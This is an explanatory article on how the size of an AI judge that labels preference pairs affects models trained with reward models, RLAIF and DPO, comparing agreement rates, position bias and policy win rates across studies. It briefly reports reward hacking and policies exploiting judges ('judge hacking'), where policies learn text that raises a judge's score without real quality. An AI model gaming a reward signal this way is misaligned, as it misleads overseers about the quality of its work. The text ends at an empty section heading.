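# How the size of an AI judge affects the quality of models trained on its preferences

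## How does a judge's preference label shape a trained model?

In preference training, a stage in building a language model, developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better one, and adjust the model to give answers more like it. Paid annotators used to do most of the marking, but much of it is now done by a second language model, the judge, a practice that began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022. A judge's size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and ranges from about a hundred million to hundreds of billions. Small judges are faster and cheaper to run, so it matters whether training on their choices produces a worse model, and how much worse.

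*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three methods that developers apply after pretraining a model on raw text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the format of questions and answers. Preference training shapes style and other qualities that people recognize but find hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference training also raised average benchmark scores, from 49.3% to 54.8% for its 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for its 70-billion-parameter model.

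### One pair and its label

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) includes an example from a public dataset of conversations, in which someone asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. Answer A tentatively names kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage as sources of vitamins and fiber. Answer B is only a question about whether the person means health benefits or, more specifically, nutrients. The human annotator preferred B, while a small judge preferred A. Training on the human's label makes a model slightly more likely to reply with a question, while training on the judge's label makes it slightly more likely to name vegetables.

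The model in training, called the policy, has usually already been through SFT, where it learns to imitate example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this imitation only indirectly teaches qualities of a whole answer, such as helpfulness. A preference pair applies to the whole answer and also includes an answer to avoid, which an imitation example lacks.

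### The reward model and reinforcement learning

The older way of using the label goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The formula assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

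Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the second form. In words, the chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The reward model's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

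The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen one's. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the vegetable list a 2 and the counter-question a 1. The loss is 0.31 under the judge's label, which marks the list as chosen, and 1.31 under the human's label, which marks the counter-question as chosen. With the human's label, the next update raises the counter-question's score and lowers the list's.

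Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with high scores. It maximizes

average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has drifted from the SFT model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it saw in training. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) adds that without the penalty, a policy can drift into odd, low-quality text that the reward model scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

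### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. The reinforcement learning objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a set of scores. Write p for the policy's probability of an answer and p₀ for the starting model's. The implied score is then β × log(p/p₀), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

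loss = −log σ( β × log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β × log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

The loss is lower when training has multiplied the policy's probability of giving the chosen answer by a larger factor than its probability of giving the rejected one.

Suppose the starting model gives the vegetable list a probability of 0.02 and the counter-question 0.05, and β is 0.5. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities because each is a product over many tokens, but the loss depends only on the ratios.) At the start, the policy is identical to the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, whichever answer is labeled as preferred. The label therefore determines only the direction of the first training step.

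Suppose that after some training on the judge's labels, the policy gives the list a probability of 0.04 and the counter-question 0.025. The ratios are then 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69. The gap of 1.39, times β, is 0.69. The logistic function turns that into two thirds, and the loss drops to 0.41. If the pair had the human's label instead, the sign of the gap would flip, the logistic function would give one third, and the same policy's loss would be 1.10.

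The label also changes the size of the update. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the order opposite the label. In the example, the weight is one third under the judge's label and two thirds under the human's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But if a judge labels most pairs sensibly and a few perversely, the perverse ones get more weight as training goes on, because the policy has learned from the rest to order them the other way.

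In this form of DPO, the judge provides a single bit per pair. Two judges that label every pair the same way will produce the same policy, apart from randomness in training, even if one has a trillion parameters and the other is tiny. On a fixed set of pairs, a judge's size can therefore affect the policy only through which pairs it labels differently and what the policy learns from those pairs.

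### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that gets its instructions in words. Lee and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 models a description of a good summary, a forum post and two candidate summaries. They used the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Because the order of the candidates affected the judge's preference, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. In their best setup for summaries, the judge also wrote its reasoning before giving its preference.

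A fine-tuned judge is trained on existing preference labels before it labels new pairs. Tao and Li split a human-labeled dataset in two and used one part to train a small language model as the judge, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. On the other part, they hid the human labels, computed the judge's implied score β × log(p/p₀) for both answers in each pair, and labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This kind of judge needs no instructions, but it depends on existing labels and learns the habits of whoever made them.

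### Where the judge enters

In Tao and Li's setup, the judge labels a fixed dataset once, and DPO then trains the policy on those labels. The judge never receives the trained policy's outputs.

In Lee and colleagues' main method, the judge labels pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy learns from the reward model. All their reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model they used, even when the much larger PaLM 2 L was the judge. A large judge's preferences therefore reach the policy only through a small model. The reward model also becomes outdated as the policy trains, because it learned from the starting model's answers and the policy's answers move away from those.

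A judge can also score answers while the model trains. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, so no separate reward model is needed. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and then rescaled. Live judging also works with DPO. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues sampled 12 answers from their 8-billion-parameter policy, had a judge score them, and paired the best with the worst. The judge therefore influences which answers enter a pair as well as which one wins. It also has to keep pace with training. A third of the machines in that run were used only for judging, and Xu and colleagues chose a smaller judge than in their fixed-dataset stage, partly to save time.

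### Measures, and what they miss

The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people picked. It treats the human label as the truth, so the vegetable pair counts as an error by the judge. But Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators agreed with one another on only 73–77% of pairs in the summary dataset used in the study. The rate also counts a verdict of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99, and it depends on which pairs go into the test. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident, which probably raised the judge's agreement rate.

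Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out human-labeled pairs that a reward model trained on the judge's labels puts in the right order. The more accurate reward model can still produce the worse policy. Lee and colleagues labeled the same summaries with two different prompts. Labels from the detailed prompt matched human labels more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, people preferred the detailed prompt's policy 59% of the time. This is only one comparison of two policies, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also found only a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the final policy, and reward models of similar accuracy could yield quite different policies.

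Win rate measures the policy itself, by how often evaluators prefer its answers to another policy's answers to the same prompts. It's the closest of these measures to what developers want, but answer length distorts it. People preferred Lee and colleagues' AI-feedback policy to the SFT model on 71% of summaries, but its summaries were also longer, averaging 164 characters against 132. A statistical correction for length lowered the win rate to 59%. When the evaluator is a model, the wording of its prompt can also change which policy wins. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also mentioned conciseness.

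Gold reward replaces the evaluators with a separate, usually larger, reward model, which is practical to run on thousands of answers. In Tao and Li's case, it gave the vegetable list 6.82 and the counter-question 3.25, so its preference matched the small judge's and not the human's. But a gold model is also a learned judge, and if it shares a bias with the training judge, its scores will rise as the trained model picks up that bias. Checking with a different judge can also be inconclusive. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) had a different judge compare 80 pairs of policy answers, and one training method won 42 of them, too few to establish an advantage.

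The training judge's score can't replace any of these. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's scores for the policies kept rising during training, while a much larger judge's scores for the same policies eventually fell.

### If only the size changes

A clean experiment would train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts and training method, and compare them. One policy would be trained on a small judge's preferences and the other on those of a large judge that is otherwise the same. Few studies use judges that differ only in size.

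Judges that differ in size often differ in training too. Tao and Li fine-tuned small judges on human labels and compared them with GPT-4, which they only prompted, so a good result for a small judge may reflect fine-tuning more than size. Prompts also matter. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the agreement rate of a single judge, PaLM 2 L, on summaries ranged from 69.8% to 78.0% depending on the prompt.

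The age of the judge model is another factor. Xu and colleagues' live judge has 27 billion parameters, and it matched or beat the older and much larger judge from their fixed-dataset stage on outside preference benchmarks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) measured how thoroughly policies could exploit judges from three model families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, exploitation leveled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Within each family the larger judge was harder to exploit, but the Llama and OLMo-2 judges of different sizes also came from different releases, so size was not the only difference between them.

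## Do larger judges agree more often with people?

Judges that only follow a prompt usually agree with people more often as they get bigger. Training judges on human labels makes size matter less, and a small trained judge can match a prompted one many times larger.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by having three PaLM 2 models judge pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The extra-small model (XS) agreed with the human annotator on 62.7% of pairs, the small one (S) on 73.8% and the large one (L) on 78.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose by about 11 points from XS to S but only about 4 from S to L. Google did not publish the models' parameter counts, so these results can't be used to calculate how much agreement rises with a given increase in size.

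Better prompts raised agreement much less than a larger judge did. L's best prompt beat its plainest one by 1.9 percentage points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 1.7 on harmlessness. But a bad prompt could lower agreement by more than a good one raised it. With eight worked examples in the prompt, L's agreement fell to 69.8%, below S's.

### Position bias

Part of XS's trouble was that its choice often depended on which summary came first, regardless of quality. Lee and colleagues measured this by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A judge that goes by content will pick the same summary both times, so its pick will change position. XS picked the same position both times on 56% of pairs, S on 21% and L on 18%. When L did this, it picked the first position 94% of the time, while S picked the second 91% of the time and XS 99%.

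Averaging the two runs is meant to cancel this pull. Suppose that c is the judge's lean toward answer A on content and b is the pull of the first position, both measured in log-odds. With A shown first, the judge gives A a probability of σ(c + b). With B shown first, the pull works against A, which gets σ(c − b). The average is

½ × [σ(c + b) + σ(c − b)]

and it's above one half whenever c is positive, whatever the value of b. The bias therefore drops out of the verdict, but it still weakens it. If c is 0.5 and there is no bias, A gets 0.62. With a strong pull toward the second position (b = −4), A gets 0.03 in one order and 0.99 in the other, for an average of 0.51. The agreement rate counts both results as a vote for A, but a reward model trained on soft labels learns almost nothing from 0.51. And if the pull differs between the two runs, the average can come down on the wrong side.

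To estimate roughly how much position bias could matter, suppose the averaged verdict was random on every pair where the judge chose the same position in both orders. To reach their overall rates, XS would have to agree with people on 79% of the remaining pairs, S on 80% and L on 84%. On that assumption, position bias explains most of XS's deficit. But the calculation probably makes XS look better than it is, because the pairs on which it chose the same response in both orders were likely the easy ones. Lee and colleagues also call position bias only one contributing factor, alongside weaker general ability.

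Newer models still have the problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen of them on answers that all came from one model and were therefore close in quality. They also allowed ties, and counted a verdict as inconsistent unless swapping the answers exactly reversed it, so their rates aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues'. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 57%. Between those two, larger models weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, the 235-billion-parameter model was inconsistent on 33% of pairs, the 4-billion one on 39% and the 30-billion one on 41%. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so in a sense it's the smallest of the three. GPT-5-Chat, at 44%, was less consistent than all three Qwen models.

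### The same comparison in other model families

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges agreed with human labels on about 1,000 pairs of answers per task. The judges were four families of open models, plus Llama-3.1 405B and GPT-4. Each judge was tested in two ways. In one, it scored each answer separately, and the higher score won. In the other, it saw both answers and chose one. All figures are percentages.

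| Judge | Scoring: summaries | Scoring: helpfulness | Scoring: harmlessness | Choosing: summaries | Choosing: helpfulness | Choosing: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3 | 72.1 | 61.9 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 61.2 | 70.2 | – | 61.0 | 66.0 | – |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7 | 73.1 | – | 58.1 | 69.8 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
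| Mistral 8x7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 74.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.8 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79.3 | 74.3 | 81.6 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 55.6 |

The Llama-3 cells for harmlessness are empty because the models' safety training led to too many invalid judgments.

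When the judges scored answers separately, the larger model in a family agreed with people more often than the smaller one in ten of eleven comparisons, and the two Gemma-2 models tied in the other. The larger models were roughly three to ten times the size of the smaller ones, and their gains ranged from about 1 percentage point to nearly 13, with a median of 3. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each rate is about 1.4 points, so several of the smaller gains could be chance. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because the larger model never did worse.

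When judges chose between two answers, the larger model did not always agree with people more often. Llama-3 70B did worse than the 8B model on summaries, and the larger Mistral agreed with people on 51.2% of harmlessness pairs, 12 points below the smaller one. Part of the reason may be how He and colleagues handled answer order. They averaged the agreement rates from the two orders, whereas Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities before picking a winner. A judge that always names the first answer gets exactly 50% under He and colleagues' method, so position bias pulls the rate toward chance instead of cancelling out. The format also mattered. GPT-4 agreed with people on 79.1% of harmlessness pairs when it scored answers separately and on 55.6% when it chose between them, a bigger gap than between any two sizes in the table.

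### How much agreement is possible?

L's 78.0% agreement with people on summaries is slightly above the estimated 73–77% agreement between human annotators on the same dataset. But L was tested only on pairs where the annotator was confident, so the higher figure doesn't mean L judges summaries better than a person does.

A judge can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator independently picks the majority's answer with probability q. Two annotators agree when both pick that answer or both pick the other one, so they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 75% of the time, q is about 0.85, and a judge that always picked the majority's answer would match a single annotator's label about 85% of the time.

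That ceiling is lower when some pairs are harder to judge than others. If half the pairs are obvious to everyone and the other half are toss-ups, two annotators still agree on 75% of pairs, but no judge can beat 75%, because it will match an annotator on only about half of the toss-ups. Real datasets fall between these cases, so 75% agreement between annotators implies a ceiling between 75% and 85%. For AlpacaFarm, a 2023 collection of human preferences on which Feng and colleagues cite 66% agreement between annotators, the same reasoning gives a ceiling between 66% and 78%.

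Noisy labels also make judges look more alike than they are. In the first, even case, when a judge picks the majority's answer one percentage point more often, its measured agreement rate rises by 2q − 1 points, or about 0.7 points when q is 0.85. At AlpacaFarm's level of disagreement, the rise is less than 0.6 points.

People are inconsistent in the swap test too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 questions from each of two sets, with a different student seeing each order. The two verdicts conflicted on 15% of pairs in the easy set and on 33% in the set where the answers were close in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 7% and 25%, but the same model judged both orders, so its rates don't include disagreement between different judges, as the students' do.

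### Judges trained on human labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained judges of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained each one as a reward model, with the Bradley-Terry loss, on human-labeled pairs. Agreement with human labels on other pairs, in percent, rose only slowly with size:

| Judge size | Average | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
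|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 62.5 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.9 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| 3 billion | 64.5 | 61.6 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 7 billion | 65.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 67.1 |

A 14-fold increase in size raised the judge's agreement with people by 3.2 points. The differences between one size and the next are uncertain because Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In another of their comparisons, the 0.5B judge scored 65.3% on harmlessness instead of 63.5%, a change almost as large as the difference between the 0.5B and 1.5B judges.

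The training method affected agreement about three times as much as the judge's size did. Averaged across two small judges (125 million and 0.5 billion parameters), agreement was 64.8% with the Bradley-Terry loss and 54.9% with the SFT-then-DPO method that Tao and Li had used.

Afzali and colleagues suggest that the curve is so flat because picking the better of two answers is a simple decision that doesn't need a big model. Training also supplies much of what a small prompted judge lacks. A prompted judge has to follow the instructions, state its choice in the right format and guess what the annotators cared about, while a trained judge learns all this from thousands of examples. The trained judge also scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias.

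Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs when prompted to judge them. A reward model of the same size, trained on human labels, ordered 79.3% of held-out pairs correctly, slightly more than the prompted PaLM 2 L did. The test sets differed, but only the prompted judges' set was filtered for confident labels, so this difference probably didn't favor the trained model.

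The noise ceiling may flatten the curve further, because a small trained judge already near the limit leaves a larger one little room to improve. But this can't be the main reason the curve is flat for summaries. The 7B Qwen judge reached only 62.9% on them, far below the 79.3% that the trained PaLM 2 XS reached on human-labeled summaries of Reddit posts. Something other than label noise, perhaps the amount of training data, probably limited judges of all four sizes. If so, the flat curve for summaries is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

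### Small trained judges against large prompted ones

With much better training data, size makes more of a difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated preference pairs. One of their tests, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Agreement with those votes was 65.3% for the Qwen3-based judge with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.6% with 1.7 billion, 69.5% with 4 billion and 70.6% with 8 billion. Prompted as judges, GPT-4o reached 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, about the same as the trained judge with 1.7 billion parameters. Two older trained reward models with 70 billion parameters reached only 64.2%.

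The base model mattered as much as size. An 8-billion-parameter judge built on Llama 3.1 reached 77.3%, almost 7 points above the Qwen3 judge of the same size trained on the same data. That gap is larger than the improvement the Qwen3 judges gained from a 13-fold increase in size.

The small judges got this good with help from large ones. Human annotators checked a core set of pairs, and a group of strong language models then labeled many more, with similar human-labeled pairs in their prompts as a guide. A reward model trained on the results helped filter the rest. In an early round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The quality of the human work mattered too. Annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 when they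 also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. Better labels therefore raised scores here about as much as a 14-fold increase in size did for Afzali and colleagues, although the tests are different.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to correctness than to popularity. It gave each judge one good answer and three bad ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. The Llama-based Skywork judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), which were among the strongest prompted models of mid-2025. The results varied widely by task. Gemini was well ahead in mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6, while the Skywork judge was far better at rejecting answers that had drifted off the question, 98.4 to 80.5. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with checkable answers, o3-mini reasoned at length before choosing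 and beat the Skywork judge, 86.2 to 80.0.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The larger one averaged 76.1 and the smaller one 72.8. The larger model was better at spotting factual errors (81.3 against 74.3) and at mathematics (69.9 against 61.7), but slightly worse on safety, precise instructions and off-topic answers. This seems sensible, since extra size gives a model more factual knowledge, but detecting an off-topic answer doesn't require that knowledge.

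Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the same split on a larger scale in *WorldPM*. They trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. Test loss on answers with deliberately planted flaws fell steadily with more data and larger models. The larger models improved on more of the tests with known right answers than the smaller ones did. Results on subjective preferences showed no trend with model size.

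Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend partly to style. As training scaled up, an answer's length and rich formatting affected their models' judgments less, but these features still affected some of the human and AI raters behind the subjective tests. A judge less swayed by style will agree with those raters less often, even if it has become better at judging content.

Liu and colleagues' judges, by contrast, agreed more with Chatbot Arena voters as model size increased. The training data may explain the difference. Their judges learned from preference data on chatbot answers, much of it checked against human labels, while Wang and colleagues' models learned from votes on a technical forum. A bigger model can learn more about raters' tastes, but only if its training data reflects them.

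### Agreement with a majority, or with other judges

A majority label doesn't show how divided people were. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a judge that always picks the short answer agrees perfectly with the majority but never with the other 40%. The agreement rate also gives a pair of answers that split the raters 51 to 49 the same weight as a pair on which they were unanimous.

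Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings can make it look better than any of those people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, score answers in eight Indian languages that three people had also rated. When scoring whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the judges had an average correlation of 0.42 with one person's ratings, compared with 0.47 between two people. The judges' correlation with the mean of all three people's ratings was higher, at 0.52, because averaging removed some of the individual raters' noise. This doesn't show that the judges did better than people, since the 0.47 came from comparing individual ratings without averaging.

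Judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In judgments of whether an answer's language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 between two judges, 0.36 between two people, and only 0.21 between a judge and a person. When 14 judges compared pairs of health answers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.45 with each other and 0.13 with people. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges share a standard that people don't use, so adding judges to a panel strengthens that standard instead of correcting it. It is unclear how far this applies to English preference pairs. Still, the five judges in the first test were all large or frontier models, so scale had not removed the problem.

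This complicates studies in which one model provides the reference labels for others. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how often their verdicts matched GPT-4o's, and by how highly GPT-4o rated their own answers. On a set of hard, mostly technical prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that models that write better answers also judge better. But both rankings relied on GPT-4o's judgments. Before comparing the rankings, they also discarded 51% of the test cases because GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers.

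## Does a larger judge from the same family give a better policy?

Three experiments have trained policies with judges of different sizes from one model family. In all three, the largest judge usually produced the best policy, but its advantage ranged from barely detectable to very large. The advantage was smallest in the experiment that used a fixed set of answer pairs and human raters, and much larger in the two where the judge labeled new answers during training and another model did most or all of the rating.

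### One policy, two judges

Lee and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 XS model to summarize Reddit posts, once with preference labels from PaLM 2 L and once with labels from PaLM 2 XS. Each judge labeled pairs of summaries of the same post, taken from an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons. Both runs used a reward model built on PaLM 2 XS. Three raters per post ranked the resulting summaries against those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

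| Stage | L as judge | XS as judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement rate | 78.0% | 62.7% | 15.3 |
| Reward model accuracy | 74.2% | 66.4% | 7.8 |
| Policy's win rate over the SFT model | 71% | 68% | 3 |
| The same win rate, corrected for length | 59% | 59% | 0 |

The gap in accuracy between the two reward models was about half the gap between the judges. The reward model trained on XS's labels was more accurate than XS, even though XS's test left out the harder pairs. Position bias may explain part of this, because many of XS's verdicts were near-even, and a reward model learns little from such verdicts, right or wrong. The reward model trained on L's labels was less accurate than L, but it was also tested on harder pairs.

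The drop from 7.8 points to 3 is harder to interpret, because a point of accuracy and a point of win rate are different units. For scale, a third policy, trained on human labels, had a reward model that was 79.3% accurate and a 73% win rate over the SFT model. Replacing the XS judge with human annotators raised reward model accuracy by 13 points but the win rate by only 5. When raters compared the human-label policy with the L policy, they split evenly. Even human labels made little difference to the final policy in this setup, so a larger judge had little room to improve on a smaller one.

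### What a 3-point gap can show

The difference between 71% and 68% had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That misses the usual 5% threshold, but it doesn't show that the policies are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.7 points for the gap and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 6 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit from the larger judge to a benefit of about 6 points, three times the 2-point gap between the L policy and the one trained on human labels.

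That interval covers only the noise in the ratings. It leaves out differences between rounds of rating and between training runs, and there was only one policy per judge. In a separate evaluation, for the experiment that compared two prompts, Lee and colleagues again used L's labels with the same detailed prompt. This time the policy's win rate over the SFT model was 67% instead of 71%. That 4-point difference is larger than the 3-point gap between L and XS.

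Lee and colleagues never had raters compare the L and XS policies directly, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the result. The L policy's 71% win rate over the SFT model corresponds to a score gap of log(0.71/0.29), or 0.90, and the XS policy's 68% corresponds to 0.75. The difference is about 0.14 before rounding, so the L policy should beat the XS policy about 54% of the time. Such estimates can be well off, though. In the prompt experiment, the two policies' win rates over the SFT model were 67% and 63%, which also implies about 54%, but raters who compared their summaries directly preferred the detailed prompt's policy 59% of the time. A direct comparison of L and XS could have shown a similar advantage or no advantage.

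Correcting for length seems to remove the remaining gap, leaving both policies with a 59% win rate. For each pair of policies, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary wins from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the L policy's win rate by 12 points and the XS policy's by 9, which suggests that the L policy's lead came from writing longer summaries. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. It also treats the whole effect of length as bias, although a longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post. The exact tie is partly luck, since the corrected rate for L's labels was 63% in the prompt experiment.

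The way Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may also have narrowed the gap. For each training run, they took four snapshots with high rewards, had a general language model compare their summaries with the SFT model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. These checks could have caught a problem that developed late in the XS run, but a developer who relied on the XS judge alone would not have had them.

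The experiment shows that training with a weak judge can produce a policy that people clearly prefer to the SFT model. It doesn't show that the judge's size is irrelevant, even for summaries. It also covers only one task and one policy size, and a small judge's mistakes might show up more in longer or more technical answers.

### The same swap without a reward model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made a similar swap on the same task and found a much larger effect. They again used PaLM 2 XS as the policy, but trained it using DPO with live judging, in which the judge compared two new summaries from the policy at each training step. They tested XS, S and L as judges.

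Another Google model, Gemini Pro, then compared each policy's summaries with those of four other models: the SFT model, a policy trained with DPO on a fixed set of human labels, an RLAIF policy whose reward model was trained on L's labels, and an RLHF policy whose reward model was trained on human labels. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Gemini Pro preferred the live-judged policy.

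| Live judge | Against SFT | Against DPO on human labels | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

The larger judge gave the better policy in every column. L's lead over XS was 13 points against the SFT model, compared with 3 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and at least 37 points against the stronger opponents. Human raters gave the policy judged by L an average of 3.95 out of 5 for quality and the one judged by XS 3.41, close to the RLHF policy's 3.38.

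These gains follow the same order as the judges' agreement rates but aren't proportional to them. Most of the rise in agreement came between XS and S, but the win rate against DPO on human labels rose by 11 points from XS to S and by 35 from S to L. One possible reason is that the agreement test used old pairs of summaries, while a live judge compares two summaries from a policy that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues note that better answers are harder to tell apart, so L's extra ability may matter most late in training.

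Gemini Pro, the evaluator, may also have exaggerated the gap. It agreed with people on only 69% of summary pairs, and it may share some biases with PaLM 2 L, which comes from the same company. A shared preference for length is an obvious possibility, since live judging produced much longer summaries. Guo and colleagues found that the policy judged by L beat the other training methods at equal length, but they didn't compare judges of different sizes this way. Gemini Pro also preferred the policy trained with DPO on human labels to the one judged by XS 64% of the time, though people scored the two almost equally, at 3.46 and 3.41. Still, Gemini Pro's biases can't explain the half-point difference in human scores between the L and XS policies.

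A second experiment trained a larger policy, PaLM 2 S, to give helpful answers in conversation. In comparisons rated by Gemini Pro, the policy beat the SFT model 77% of the time when trained with XS as the judge and 92% with L. Against a model trained with DPO on human labels, the win rates were 59% and 89%. The larger judge's advantage therefore extended beyond summaries and the smallest policy.

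### Why the two experiments disagree on the amount

In all the experiments, the larger judge did better, or at least no worse. Their designs differ mainly in the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, L's preferences reached the policy only through a reward model, an XS-sized network trained on old summaries. To measure the effect of this step, Guo and colleagues repeated their live training with the RLAIF reward model, trained on L's labels, in place of L itself. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, the resulting policy won less than 30% of the time against the one that L had judged directly.

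This suggests that a larger judge helps less when its labels are used to train a small reward model, because the small model can lose much of the information in those labels. But the reward model was also out of date by the end of training, so its small size may not be the main problem. The two experiments also used different raters and training algorithms, and neither group ran a combination that would separate these causes, such as live training with reward models learned from XS's and L's labels.

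### Later swaps

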